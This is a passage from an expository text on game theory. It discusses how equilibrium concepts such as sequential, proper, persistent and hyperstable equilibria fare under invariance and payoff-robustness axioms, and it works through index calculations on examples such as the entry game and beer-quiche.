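Thompson's reduced form removes only copies of pure strategies. Kohlberg and Mertens also remove pure strategies that duplicate mixtures, and they added a transformation that replaces a final chance move with its expected payoffs. A choice between a sure payoff and a lottery at the end of a tree is then equivalent to a choice between two numbers.

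Few people would object to a transformation that redraws two simultaneous moves in the opposite order. Splitting one choice into two is more contentious, because the player reaches a new point in the tree after making the first half of the choice, and backward induction applies there.

### Concepts that depend on the tree

Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, is one of the most widely used concepts for trees. It specifies the players' strategies and also their beliefs about where they are in the tree whenever they have to move. Each player's strategy must be optimal at every such point given those beliefs, even at points that play does not reach. Hillas and Kohlberg show with the following game that it violates invariance:

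| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | (3,5) | (3,5) |
| **M** | (2,0) | (4,1) |
| **B** | (1,1) | (2,0) |

In one tree, player 1 chooses directly among T, M and B. T ends the game. After M or B, player 2 chooses between L and R without knowing which one player 1 chose. In one sequential equilibrium, player 1 plays T and player 2 plans to play L. If player 2 had to move, she would believe that B was at least as likely as M, which makes L optimal. Player 1 then prefers T, with a payoff of 3, to M, with a payoff of 2. Sequential equilibrium allows player 2's belief because M and B are both mistakes here, and the definition doesn't restrict which mistake is more likely.

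In another tree, player 1 has the same three options, but he first chooses between T and In, and after In he chooses between M and B. M is better than B against either column, so he would choose M after In. Player 2 must then expect M and play R, which gives player 1 a payoff of 4. He therefore chooses In, and no sequential equilibrium contains T.

The positive-index solution is the same for both trees because it depends only on the payoff table. The equilibrium (M, R) is strict and has index +1. The other component contains the equilibria in which player 1 plays T and player 2 plays L with probability at least 1/2, and its index is 0 because the indices of all components sum to +1.

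A redundant move can also change what sequential equilibrium predicts without changing the outcome. In a game by Kohlberg and Mertens that Hillas and Kohlberg reproduce, player 1 can end the game with T or continue with M or B, and again player 2 does not observe which. The table lists player 1's payoffs, and player 2's are the same numbers with the opposite sign:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 1 |
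| **M** | 2 | −2 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 |

After he continues, the players are in a game of matching pennies with stakes of 2, which is worth 0 to each. Player 1 therefore prefers T, and player 2 plans to play L with probability 1/2. Now suppose that a player 1 who has decided to continue has another option, Y. It is a lottery that gives the payoffs of T with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise has the same effect as M. Y duplicates a mixture of T and M, so the reduced normal form does not change. But Y does change the part of the tree after T has been declined, because until now player 1 could not return to T from there. If $q$ is the probability of L, his payoffs from B and Y are

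$$B:\; 2-4q,\qquad\qquad Y:\; 4(1-\alpha)q+3\alpha-2.$$

At $q=1/2$, Y gives him $\alpha$, which is more than the 0 he gets from M or B. Player 2 minimises the most that he can get by choosing $q$ so that B and Y pay the same:

$$q=\frac{4-3\alpha}{8-4\alpha}.$$

This equals 5/12 for $\alpha=1/2$ and approaches 1/4 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Player 1 still gets less than 1 by continuing, so he plays T. An option that adds nothing to the normal form has thus changed the only sequential equilibrium.

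Hillas and Kohlberg infer that no concept that selects single equilibria can satisfy both backward induction and invariance. This is another reason to let solutions be sets, besides the arguments from ties and from dominated strategies. The equilibria of this game are the profiles in which player 1 plays T and $q$ is anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. This set is the same for every $\alpha$ and contains the sequential equilibrium of each of these trees. It is also the game's only component of equilibria, so the positive-index solution selects it.

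### Concepts that depend on duplicates in the normal form

Working with the normal form does not guarantee invariance. Proper equilibrium, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1978, assumes that players are much less likely to make mistakes that reduce their payoffs more. Van Damme proved that a proper equilibrium of a normal form induces a sequential equilibrium in every tree with that normal form. In the game with the lottery, once Y is one of the rows, player 2's probability of L in a proper equilibrium must therefore equal $(4-3\alpha)/(8-4\alpha)$, which also changes with $\alpha$.

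A rule that makes all mistakes equally likely is even more sensitive to duplicates, as the entry game shows. Suppose that player 1 intends to stay out but plays each of the other two rows by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. Player 2 then gains $\varepsilon$ from ℓ and $3\varepsilon$ from r, so she plans to play r, and player 1 is better off staying out. If we write the row (In, L) four times, player 2 gains $4\varepsilon$ from ℓ and still gains $3\varepsilon$ from r. She now plans to play ℓ, and player 1 enters.

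Persistent equilibrium fails for a different reason. In *Persistent Equilibria in Strategic Games*, Kalai and Samet (1984) restrict each player to a closed, convex set of mixed strategies. They call such a restriction absorbing if it contains a best reply for each player to every nearby strategy profile. A persistent retract is a minimal absorbing restriction, and a persistent equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that belongs to one. In the Battle of the Sexes, the persistent retracts are the two strict equilibria, so the mixed equilibrium is not persistent.

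For example, suppose we add a row C to matching pennies, in which player 1 tosses a fair coin. When player 2 leans even slightly towards heads or tails, player 1's only best reply is either heads or tails. An absorbing restriction must contain both of these strategies and all mixtures of them, but it doesn't need C, so the only persistent retract leaves C out. The equilibrium in which player 1 plays C and player 2 mixes equally is therefore not persistent, although the equivalent equilibrium in which player 1 mixes equally between heads and tails is.

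Myerson rejected the concept because it violates invariance. In this example the failure is mild, since both equilibria describe a fair coin toss, and theorists have found ways to repair it. In *Invariance properties of persistent equilibria and related solution concepts*, Vermeulen, Jansen and Balkenborg (2001) show that a slight change to the definition of a persistent retract gives it all the invariance properties they consider. In *Making Solutions Invariant*, Vermeulen, Jansen and Potters (2003) give a general procedure for making a concept invariant and study which of its other properties survive. So a violation of invariance doesn't always discredit the idea behind a concept.

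Some newer work on game trees looks for partial invariance. Dilmé (2024), in *Sequentially Stable Outcomes*, selects outcomes rather than strategies. An outcome is sequentially stable if, after any small disturbance to behaviour, a slight change in payoffs is enough to produce an equilibrium with a similar outcome. Such outcomes exist in every finite game and satisfy a version of invariance to simultaneous moves. In signalling games with generic payoffs, they are the same as the outcomes of stable sets.

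### Why the positive-index solution passes

Adding or deleting duplicate strategies does not change the index of a component. The components of the two games also correspond one to one, because the strategies equivalent to a given strategy form a convex set. A component maps to a connected set in the smaller game, and mapping back replaces each point with a convex set, so the result is also connected. A component therefore cannot split in two or merge with another.

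A concept that selects every component with positive index therefore selects the two strict equilibria in the Battle of the Sexes, with or without the coin row. Govindan and colleagues use this argument to prove that the positive-index solution satisfies the axiom.

### How far equivalence can stretch

One reason to ignore duplicate strategies is that they leave the equilibria unchanged, but a concept based on the index cannot ignore every added strategy with this property. Govindan and Wilson (2025) show that a game and a larger game containing it can have exactly the same equilibria even though some of them have different indices in the two games. An axiom requiring the same solutions whenever the equilibria are the same would therefore rule out the positive-index solution.

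They also give a pair of trees that differ by one move. The smaller tree has two components of equilibria, with outcomes (3,6) and (4,3). Only (3,6) survives iterated deletion of dominated strategies, so its component has index +1 and the other has index 0. Adding a move for player 1 leaves these outcomes unchanged, but now only (4,3) survives and the indices are swapped. The pair shows that having the same equilibrium outcomes is too weak a test of equivalence. On its own, it does not show that an axiom about equal equilibria is too strong, because the larger game has more equilibria than the smaller one.

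The entry game allows a similar construction with small numbers. Add a row N in which player 1 enters and waits to see player 2's choice before matching it, while she can't tell that he is waiting:

| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | (2,2) | (2,2) |
| **In, L** | (3,1) | (0,0) |
| **In, R** | (0,0) | (1,3) |
| **N** | (3,1) | (1,3) |

The equilibrium payoffs are still (2,2) and (3,1). However, N weakly dominates both old ways of entering. Once we delete those, r weakly dominates ℓ, and once we delete ℓ, player 1 gets 2 from staying out and 1 from N. The component in which player 1 stays out now has index +1 and the component with payoffs (3,1) has index 0, the reverse of their indices in the original game.

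The solution can reasonably change here. Without N, player 2 can infer from player 1's entry that he intends to play L, since In followed by R gives him a lower payoff than staying out. With N, he may have entered to match whatever she does, and r is then her best choice. Unlike a duplicate, N lets player 1 do something he could not do before and changes what player 2 should conclude if he enters.

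Govindan and Wilson therefore look for links between games that are stronger than having the same equilibria. One such link is that the larger game has the same best replies as the smaller one whenever all players use the original strategies. This link holds if every added strategy is strictly dominated. They use links of this kind for further axioms about dominated strategies and added players.

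### The objection that presentation matters

Reinhard Selten and others reject the reduction of trees to normal forms because they think that it loses information. Hillas and Kohlberg illustrate the disagreement with a game in which player 1 can take a payoff of 5 or enter. His payoffs are on the left and player 2's on the right:

| | Player 1: L | C | R | Player 2: L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
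| **T** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **BU** | 8 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| **BD** | 0 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

In the tree, every equilibrium of the subgame after entry gives player 1 more than 5, so he should enter. The table has no dominated strategies, and T is an equilibrium strategy if player 2 mixes equally between L and C. On Selten's view, T might be reasonable in the table even though it is unreasonable in the tree.

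Hillas and Kohlberg reply that a player who must choose his whole plan in advance can consider everything he would have considered during play, with the same effect on his incentives. Index calculations support this view in this example. The equilibria (BU, L) and (BD, C) are strict, so each has index +1. The component with payoffs (6,3) has index −1, which one can check by slightly changing player 1's payoff at (BU, R). The indices sum to +1, so the component in which player 1 plays T has index 0. The positive-index solution therefore excludes T using only the table, which deleting dominated strategies cannot do.

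Another objection is that real people respond to presentation. Govindan and Wilson describe their invariance axioms as the absence of framing effects, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's term for the finding that some people react differently to the same information when it is presented differently. One could test this for games by giving one group a game tree and another its normal form. If the groups played differently, invariance would describe behaviour poorly.

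Defenders of the axiom can accept such a result. Hillas and Kohlberg say they do not claim that people's actual strategies are invariant. They ask which behaviour is self-enforcing among rational players, and by that standard a player who changes his mind because someone redrew the game tree has made a mistake.

This reply fits Kohlberg and Mertens's programme better than sustainability. Myerson asked which equilibria can last as norms in a society, and norms depend on how people recognise the situation they are in. Two game trees with the same reduced normal form might look so different that a society has a norm for one and none for the other. Someone who prefers equilibria of index +1 because of Myerson's argument about norms therefore needs a separate reason to accept invariance. Myerson evidently thought such a reason existed, since he rejected persistent equilibrium for violating invariance.

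## Robustness to payoff perturbations

The payoffs in a model are estimates. An economist who sets a player's payoff at 2 would usually accept 2.001 just as readily, so a prediction that holds at 2 and fails at 2.001 is not very useful. The robustness axiom of Govindan and colleagues excludes such predictions by requiring every game with nearby payoffs to have a nearby solution.

Let $C$ be a solution of a game $G$, and let $U$ be any neighbourhood of $C$. There must be a $\delta>0$ such that every game with the same players and strategies as $G$, and with payoffs that all differ from those of $G$ by less than $\delta$, has a solution inside $U$.

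The positive-index solution satisfies the axiom. Suppose $C$ is a component with positive index, and choose $U$ so that it contains no other equilibria, even on its boundary. After a small enough change in payoffs, the indices of the new game's components inside $U$ add up to the index of $C$. Since this sum is positive, at least one of these components has positive index and is therefore a solution of the new game.

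### Nearby solutions and nearby equilibria

The axiom would be weaker if it required only a nearby Nash equilibrium, as the Battle of the Sexes with the extra row c, in which player 1 tosses a fair coin, shows. Its mixed equilibria form an interval of index −1, so every game with similar payoffs has an equilibrium near the interval. If c instead gives player 1 slightly less than the coin toss does, mixing t and b equally is strictly better than c, and the only equilibrium left near the interval is the original mixed one. This new game is in the base class, where the index rule rejects that equilibrium. A concept that agrees with the index rule on the base class therefore violates the axiom if it selects the interval.

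The weaker demand dates from 1962, when Wu Wen-tsün and Jiang Jia-he called an equilibrium essential if every game with similar payoffs has an equilibrium close to it. All regular equilibria are essential because they move smoothly with the payoffs, so the property doesn't distinguish between index +1 and index −1. In *Further results on essential Nash equilibria in normal-form games*, Carbonell-Nicolau (2015) found a large collection of games with infinitely many strategies that has a dense subset, with a topologically negligible complement, in which every game has only essential equilibria.

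The one-row game has no essential equilibrium, since breaking player 2's tie leaves only $q=1$ or only $q=0$, depending on the direction. The whole interval does have the property, since both of these equilibria belong to it. Pahl calls a set payoff-robust if every game with sufficiently similar payoffs has an equilibrium near the set. An essential equilibrium is then a payoff-robust set with one member. (The term "essential component" has a different meaning, a component whose index is not zero.)

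### Every nearby game or some nearby game

Another way to extend a rule from regular games to all games is to keep an equilibrium if it is the limit of index +1 equilibria of regular games whose payoffs converge to those of the original game. This always selects at least one equilibrium, because each regular game has an equilibrium with index +1, and any sequence of these equilibria has a convergent subsequence whose limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

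The limit rule and the robustness axiom give different answers for the game with payoffs (1,1) at (t, l) and (0,0) everywhere else. Raising the payoffs at (b, r) slightly gives that equilibrium index +1, so the limit rule keeps it in the original game, even though both players use weakly dominated strategies. Lowering the payoffs at (b, r) slightly eliminates the equilibrium. The robustness axiom requires a nearby solution in every nearby game, so lowering the payoffs is enough to reject (b, r), which has index 0 in the original game.

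The limit rule is also too permissive in the entry game. If player 2 gets slightly more from r when player 1 stays out, the game has equilibria of index +1 in which player 1 stays out, so the rule keeps that outcome. In the one-row game, the rule selects $q=0$ and $q=1$ as separate solutions, but neither is robust, because each depends on which way the tie breaks.

### Forced mistakes are a smaller class of changes

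Kohlberg and Mertens's stable sets, and the later version due to Mertens, need to be robust only to small mistakes in play. Suppose that player $j$, whatever he intends, plays the mixed strategy $\tau_j$ with a small probability $\delta_j$. If he intends $s_j$, he actually plays $(1-\delta_j)s_j+\delta_j\tau_j$. The game with mistakes is therefore equivalent to a game without them in which the payoffs are

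$$G'(s)=G\big((1-\delta_1)s_1+\delta_1\tau_1,\;\dots,\;(1-\delta_N)s_N+\delta_N\tau_N\big).$$

This is a very restricted kind of payoff perturbation. In a two-player game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, one can vary $2mn$ payoffs independently, but only $m+n$ numbers describe the mistakes, one for each pure strategy.

The restriction matters for dominated strategies. Take again the one-row game with the extra row M:

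| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | (3,2) | (2,2) |
| **M** | (1,1) | (0,0) |

The equilibria are the same interval as without M, but L now weakly dominates R. If player 1 plays M by mistake with any positive probability, player 2 strictly prefers L, so mistakes can never make her prefer R. However, a payoff perturbation that raises her payoff at (T, R) from 2 to $2+\varepsilon$ makes (T, R) the only equilibrium. Any payoff-robust set must therefore contain (T, R), although R is weakly dominated. A solution that must be robust to a larger class of changes may have to include more equilibria.

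Hyperstable sets can include dominated strategies, but this matters less in game trees with generic payoffs. Pahl and Pimienta point out that every hyperstable outcome in these games is also the outcome of a stable set in Mertens's sense. The dominated strategies then affect only what players would do at points that play never reaches.

### Hyperstable sets

Payoff-robustness on its own depends on how one describes the game. In the one-row game, the set consisting of just the two endpoints $q=0$ and $q=1$ is payoff-robust, because each way of breaking the tie leads to one of them. Now give player 2 a third column that duplicates a fair coin toss between the first two, so it pays (5/2, 2) against T. If this column instead pays her $2+\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon>0$, she always uses it, and the only equilibrium corresponds to $q=1/2$, which is not near either endpoint. The same argument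 works with a duplicate for any other $q$, so only the whole interval remains payoff-robust when any such duplicate can be added.

Kohlberg and Mertens call a closed set of equilibria hyperstable if, in every equivalent game, the corresponding set is payoff-robust. Hyperstability thus combines robustness to payoff perturbations with invariance. They also require the set to be minimal, which Govindan and colleagues leave out of their version. The endpoints are not hyperstable, and for the same reason no connected proper subset of a component is hyperstable in the generic two-player game trees that Pahl and Pimienta study.

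Every component with nonzero index is hyperstable. In 1997 Govindan and Wilson conjectured something stronger, that the payoff-robust components are exactly those with nonzero index, without any mention of equivalent games. Hauk and Hurkens refuted this in 2002 with a counterexample. The following game shows how a component can have index 0 and still be payoff-robust:

| | l | m | r |
|---|---|---|---|
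| **Out** | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| **A** | (1,2) | (−1,0) | (−1,1) |
| **B** | (1,0) | (1,1) | (−5,0) |
| **C** | (−1,0) | (1,0) | (−1,1) |
| **D** | (−5,2) | (1,1) | (1,0) |
| **E** | (−1,0) | (−1,0) | (1,1) |
| **F** | (1,0) | (−5,1) | (1,0) |

Player 1 prefers A to Out if l has probability above 1/2, C if m does, and E if r does. He prefers B to Out if r has probability below 1/6, D if l does, and F if m does. So he stays out as long as player 2 plays each column with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. These mixtures form a hexagon. Player 1 is indifferent between Out and one other row on each side, and between Out and two other rows at each corner. In order around the hexagon, the pairs at the corners are A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E, E and F, and F and A.

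Suppose player 2 gets small, unequal bonuses for her columns when player 1 stays out. Her indifference disappears, but player 1 can restore it by entering occasionally with a suitable pair of rows:

- If l has the largest bonus, he uses B and C, which reward m and r.
- If r has the largest bonus, he uses A and B, which can raise l and m relative to r by any amounts needed.
- If m has the largest bonus, he uses C and D.

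Each pair meets at a corner of the hexagon, so there is always a nearby equilibrium. The extra payoffs of 1 in rows A and D make the three cases overlap slightly, so no gap opens if all the other payoffs also change a little. The component is therefore payoff-robust.

To find the component's index, suppose that only l receives a bonus, equal to $\varepsilon$. Exactly two equilibria remain near the component. In one, player 1 plays B and C with probability $\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$ each and player 2 plays l, m and r with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. In the other, player 1 plays E and F with probability $\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$ each and player 2 swaps the probabilities of m and r. After adding 6 to player 1's payoffs and 1 to player 2's, the determinants in Shapley's formula are 72 and $1+3\varepsilon$ for one equilibrium and 72 and $-(1+3\varepsilon)$ for the other. The equilibria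 have indices +1 and −1, which sum to 0, so the component has index 0.

As one goes around the hexagon, the direction of the compensation that player 1 can offer rotates through slightly more than a full circle and then all the way back. The component is robust because the compensation takes every direction at least once, even though its net number of turns is zero.

This protection fails when duplicate strategies are added. If player 2 has extra columns that copy various mixtures of l, m and r, each column can carry its own bonus. The bonus then varies with the mixture she plays, and it can be chosen to point in a direction that the rows on that side of the hexagon cannot offset. Govindan and Wilson credit von Schemde with the general result that, in two-player games where a player can take an outside option, a component is hyperstable if and only if its index is nonzero. The component above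 is therefore payoff-robust but not hyperstable.

### One bound for all equivalent games

A game has infinitely many equivalent games, since one can go on adding duplicates for ever. Hyperstability allows a different margin of error for each of them. Uniform hyperstability requires a common margin. If $C$ is the set of equilibria and $\bar G$ stands for a game equivalent to $G$, the two conditions are:

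- **Hyperstable:** for every neighbourhood $U$ of $C$ and every $\bar G$, there is a $\delta>0$ such that every game within $\delta$ of $\bar G$ has an equilibrium equivalent to a profile in $U$.
- **Uniformly hyperstable:** for every neighbourhood $U$ of $C$, there is a $\delta>0$ such that, for every $\bar G$, every game within $\delta$ of $\bar G$ has an equilibrium equivalent to a profile in $U$.

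The only difference is that hyperstability lets $\delta$ depend on $\bar G$, while uniform hyperstability requires one $\delta$ that works for every $\bar G$. If the largest $\delta$ that works were 1/10 with one duplicate strategy, 1/100 with two, 1/1000 with three, and so on, the set could be hyperstable without being uniformly hyperstable, because no positive number is smaller than all of these.

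Wilson and Govindan (2005), in *Essential Equilibria*, proved that the connected uniformly hyperstable sets of a finite game are exactly its components of nonzero index. The theorem holds for any number of players and does not require genericity. It also gives a strategic interpretation of nonzero index, which the definition by determinants and displacement maps does not provide.

A nonzero index is sufficient by the boundary argument used to define the index of a component. Every profile of an equivalent game corresponds to a profile of $G$ with the same payoffs, and any profitable deviation in $G$ is still available in the equivalent game, perhaps as a mixture. So the margin that keeps equilibria off the boundary in $G$ works for all equivalent games.

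The converse is based on a theorem about maps that Barrett O'Neill published in 1953. A component of fixed points has index 0 exactly when arbitrarily small changes to the map can remove all the fixed points near it. *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria* gives a stronger form for two or more dimensions. Given any finite set of points in the component, and an integer for each point such that the integers add up to the component's index, a small change to the map makes those points the only nearby fixed points, with those integers as their indices.

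To apply this to games, one has to turn a change in a map into a change in payoffs. Suppose a component has index 0.

1. There is a map close to the players' best-reply map that has no fixed point near the component.
2. Because the maps are close, the reply that the new map prescribes at any profile is nearly a best reply. A player who follows it loses only a small amount, so a small bonus makes it an exact best reply.
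3. The size of the bonus has to vary with the profile in a way that expected payoffs in the original game cannot reproduce. Duplicates solve this problem. Each player gets a pure strategy for every mixture on a fine grid, and the bonuses depend on which grid points the players choose. A tiny penalty stops players from combining distant grid points, as in the construction for sustainable equilibria.
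4. An equilibrium near the component would now correspond to a fixed point of the new map, and there are none.

The method shows why the theorem needs the word "uniformly". Smaller bonuses require a map closer to the original and a finer grid, and therefore more duplicates. For every $\delta$, a perturbation smaller than $\delta$ removes the equilibria in some equivalent game, which refutes uniform hyperstability. Refuting plain hyperstability would require a single equivalent game in which arbitrarily small perturbations remove them. Govindan and Wilson's earlier draft stated the theorem for "hyperstable" components, without "uniformly".

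Govindan, Laraki and Pahl prove a version of O'Neill's stronger theorem for games. After adding suitable duplicates, one can choose any finite set of completely mixed profiles close enough to a component, assign each +1 or −1 so that the total equals the component's index, and find a small payoff perturbation that makes exactly these profiles the nearby equilibria, with the assigned indices. The index is therefore the only restriction a component puts on the pattern of equilibria that small changes can produce. Whether the theorem extends to integers other than +1 and −1 is open, but Pahl's result that a mixed equilibrium can have any index suggests that it might.

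### Game trees with generic payoffs

Pahl and Pimienta proved that in two-player game trees with perfect recall and generic payoffs, a component is hyperstable if and only if its index is not zero, so no stronger form of hyperstability is needed. The entry game shows how they overcame the difficulty with the grid.

In the component where player 1 stays out, player 2 plans to play r with probability at least 1/3. Two of the three equilibria of the part of the game after entry meet this condition. One is (R, r), with index +1. In the other, which has index −1, player 1 plays L and player 2 plays r, each with probability 3/4. These indices sum to 0, so Pahl and Pimienta can replace the part after entry with an equivalent game $\bar G$ and then perturb $\bar G$ slightly to get a game $\bar G^{\delta}$ with no equilibrium in which player 2 deters entry.

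They now add a chance move at the start. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the players play the entry game, with $\bar G$ after entry. With probability $\varepsilon$ they go directly to $\bar G^{\delta}$. Player 1 sees which has happened, but when player 2 has to move, she doesn't know whether chance or player 1's entry led to her move. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which player 1 stays out. Player 2 would then move only if chance had chosen $\bar G^{\delta}$, so she and player 1 would have to play an equilibrium of $\bar G^{\delta}$. In every such equilibrium her strategy fails to deter entry, so player 1 would enter.

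When $\varepsilon=0$, plans for the branch that never occurs are duplicates, and the game is equivalent to the original entry game. Reducing $\varepsilon$ while holding $\bar G^{\delta}$ fixed makes the perturbation smaller without changing the number of duplicates. Player 2's incentives don't weaken as $\varepsilon$ falls, because if player 1 stays out, player 2's choice matters only in that branch. The component therefore fails plain hyperstability, since arbitrarily small changes to a single equivalent game remove it.

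The entry game doesn't need this construction, since a small bonus for ℓ when player 1 stays out is enough. But the chance move answers an objection to such bonuses. Changing the tree's payoffs cannot produce them, because after Out the game is over and player 2's plan makes no difference to anyone. Someone who takes the tree literally might therefore allow changes only at its end points, and staying out survives those, because player 1 strictly prefers 2 to anything he can get if player 2 plays r. With the chance move, the bonus represents a small probability that player 2's plan will matter for another reason, which a modeller should worry about.

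Govindan and Wilson report that Pahl and Pimienta, in a manuscript still in preparation, have extended the equivalence to trees with any number of players. Govindan and Wilson cite both results as proved, so for generic trees the hyperstable and uniformly hyperstable components are the same.

### An example: beer and quiche

In practice, one can test for hyperstability without looking at any equivalent game. Pahl and Pimienta apply the index to several economic models, including repeated games, Michael Spence's model of education as a signal, and In-Koo Cho and David Kreps's 1987 beer–quiche game.

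In the beer–quiche game, a sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only he knows which. He chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. A receiver sees his choice and decides whether to fight him. A strong sender gets 1 for having beer, and a weak sender gets 1 for having quiche. Both types also get 2 if the receiver doesn't fight. The receiver gets 1 for fighting a weak sender or not fighting a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

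There are two components of equilibria. In one, both types have beer, the receiver doesn't fight after beer, and she plans to fight after quiche with probability at least 1/2. A weak sender gets 2 from beer and would get at most $1+2\times 1/2=2$ from quiche. In the other component, both types have quiche and the receiver plans to fight after beer with probability at least 1/2, so a strong sender can't gain by switching to beer.

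Suppose the receiver gets a small bonus for planning not to fight after beer when both types have quiche. Near the quiche component, a weak sender gets 3 from quiche and at most 1 from beer, so he never chooses beer. Any sender who chooses beer is therefore strong, and the receiver does better not to fight him. If neither type chooses beer, the bonus makes her prefer not to fight after beer, so she never does. A strong sender then switches to beer, which gives him 3 instead of 2. No equilibrium remains near the quiche component, so its index is 0. Since the indices sum to +1, the beer component has index +1 and is hyperstable.

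The beer component survives a similar bonus. Suppose the receiver gets 0.001 for planning not to fight after quiche when both types have beer. If weak senders have quiche about 1 per cent of the time, the gain from fighting them offsets the bonus, and she is again willing to fight with probability 1/2. Weak senders are then indifferent, so there is an equilibrium close to the original ones. The index therefore rules out the quiche outcome for the same reason an economist might give in words, which is that only a strong sender could hope to gain by switching to beer, so a receiver who sees beer has no reason to fight.

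### The gap for other games

For games that do not come from generic trees, it is not known whether every hyperstable component has nonzero index. Hauk and Hurkens suggested after their counterexample that the hyperstable components are exactly those with nonzero index. Govindan and Wilson now conjecture instead that some finite game has a component of index 0 that is hyperstable but not uniformly hyperstable. No proof or counterexample seems to have appeared by late 2026.

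If they are right, invariance and payoff-robustness together will not characterise nonzero index in all finite games, and one will need the common bound. The bound is harder to defend than the conditions it strengthens. Being unsure about payoffs is a reason to want robustness, and thinking that duplicates are irrelevant is a reason to want invariance, but neither implies that the margin of error should stay the same however many duplicates one adds. One could argue that if duplicates change nothing, they shouldn't change the margin either, but this is a further claim about what invariance means. Govindan and colleagues build the common bound into their uniform robustness axiom, which requires nearby solutions instead of nearby equilibria.

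Pahl recently settled a special case in which even duplicates are unnecessary. He considers isolated equilibria in which every player uses every strategy and the indifference conditions reduce to one equation in one unknown. He calls these equilibria monogenic and shows that such an equilibrium is payoff-robust if and only if its index is nonzero.

His running example is a three-player game by E. Solan and O. N. Solan, in which each player chooses a or b. Let players 1, 2 and 3 choose a with probabilities $\tfrac12+z$, $\tfrac12+x$ and $\tfrac12+y$. Their gains from choosing a instead of b are then

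$$4(x-y+xy),\qquad 4(y-z+yz),\qquad 4(z-x+zx).$$

All three are zero when everyone mixes equally, so this is an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 gets a small bonus $c$ for choosing a. Setting the three gains to zero and eliminating $y$ and $z$ leaves

$$12x^2+2cx+c=0.$$

With no bonus, the equation has a double root at $x=0$. With a small positive bonus it has no real root, so no equilibrium remains nearby. With a small negative bonus it has two roots, one on each side of zero, whose equilibria have indices +1 and −1. The equal mixture therefore has index 0 and is not payoff-robust. If the equation's lowest-order term were cubic, its graph would cross zero and a root would survive every small change. This is why nonzero index and payoff-robustness coincide for monogenic equilibria. In a three-player game with two strategies per player, every isolated equilibrium that uses all strategies is monogenic.

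Outside this class, Pahl leaves open whether an equilibrium in which everyone uses every strategy can have index 0 and still be payoff-robust, though he believes it can. The obvious way to build an example is to convert a system of polynomials with a suitable root into a game, using Ruchira Datta's method. But the game has more payoffs to vary than the polynomials have coefficients, so a root that persists under every small change of coefficients may correspond to an equilibrium that does not persist under every small change of payoffs. An example would bear on Govindan and Wilson's conjecture only if the equilibrium also remained robust after adding any number of duplicates.

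## How the axioms together single out the positive-index components

The index rule determines the solutions in the base class. Five axioms for all finite games (existence, irrelevance of inferior replies, connectedness, invariance and robustness) restrict what a solution concept may select outside that class. An extension is a solution concept that applies to all finite games and agrees with the index rule on the base class. In the 2021 revision of *On Sustainable Equilibria*, Govindan and colleagues show that the positive-index solution is an extension that satisfies all five axioms, and then look for a condition that excludes the other candidates.

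### Checking the positive-index solution

In a base-class game every component is a single equilibrium with index +1 or −1, so the positive-index components are exactly the equilibria that the index rule selects. Existence holds because a finite game has finitely many components and their indices sum to +1, so at least one is positive. Connectedness holds because components are connected by definition. Invariance holds because duplicate strategies don't change the index. Robustness holds because if nearby indices have a positive sum, at least one of them is positive.

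Proving irrelevance requires showing that the set remains a whole component, as well as that inferior replies leave its index unchanged. If a strategy is an inferior reply to every equilibrium in a component $C$, it is also an inferior reply to all profiles close to $C$. The games with and without the strategy therefore have the same equilibria near $C$, so $C$ is a component of both.

### What the separate axioms exclude

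Govindan and colleagues consider a rule that selects the equilibria with index +1 in the base class and every component of nonzero index elsewhere, and say it is unclear whether the axioms rule out such rules. Taken literally, this rule violates invariance. Adding a row for a fair coin toss to the Battle of the Sexes puts the game outside the base class, so the rule would select its interval of mixed equilibria, which has index −1. In the equivalent game without that row, it would reject the mixed equilibrium. A rival rule would have to be more selective and keep only components that the axioms cannot rule out.

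Suppose a game outside the base class has a regular equilibrium with index −1. Every nearby game has exactly one equilibrium close to this one, also with index −1. Some of these nearby games are regular, and the index rule rejects the equilibrium there. Therefore, no extension that satisfies robustness can select the original equilibrium.

This determines the solution of the two-player minimal diversity game with four strategies, which irrelevance could not reduce to a game in the base class. Its equal mixture is regular and has index −1, so the solution must lie in the other component, which has index +2. The same argument applies to the three-player game with indices −1 and +2. Its mixed equilibrium is regular, so an extension that satisfies existence and robustness must select the pure equilibrium with index +2, although no equilibrium of the game is sustainable.

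Robustness can also exclude a whole interval. Suppose player 1 can take a payoff of 3/2 or enter the Battle of the Sexes:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | (3/2, 3/2) | (3/2, 3/2) |
| **t** | (3,2) | (0,0) |
| **b** | (0,0) | (2,3) |

Player 1 stays out if player 2 plays l with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. The profiles (t, l) and (b, r) are strict equilibria with index +1 each, so the component in which he stays out has index −1. If player 2 gets a small bonus $\varepsilon$ for l when player 1 stays out, she plays l for certain unless he sometimes enters and plays b, against which r is better for her. He is willing to do that only when l has probability 1/4, because b then gives him 3/2, the same as staying out. If he plays b with probability $\varepsilon/(3+\varepsilon)$, player 2 is indifferent between l and r. This is the only equilibrium left near the component, and its index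 is −1. The new game is in the base class, where the index rule excludes this equilibrium, so robustness excludes the original component.

This argument fails to exclude a component only if the equilibria that survive nearby always include one with index +1, which can happen without duplicates. For example, the game with the hexagon has a payoff-robust component of index 0. In any base-class game with similar payoffs, the equilibria near this component have indices +1 and −1 that sum to 0, so at least one has index +1. We therefore cannot use a nearby base-class game to show that this component violates robustness. Invariance helps because some equivalent game has arbitrarily small perturbations that leave no equilibrium near the component. But nobody has shown that a suitable equivalent game exists for every component whose index is zero or negative.

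### Uniform robustness and the theorem

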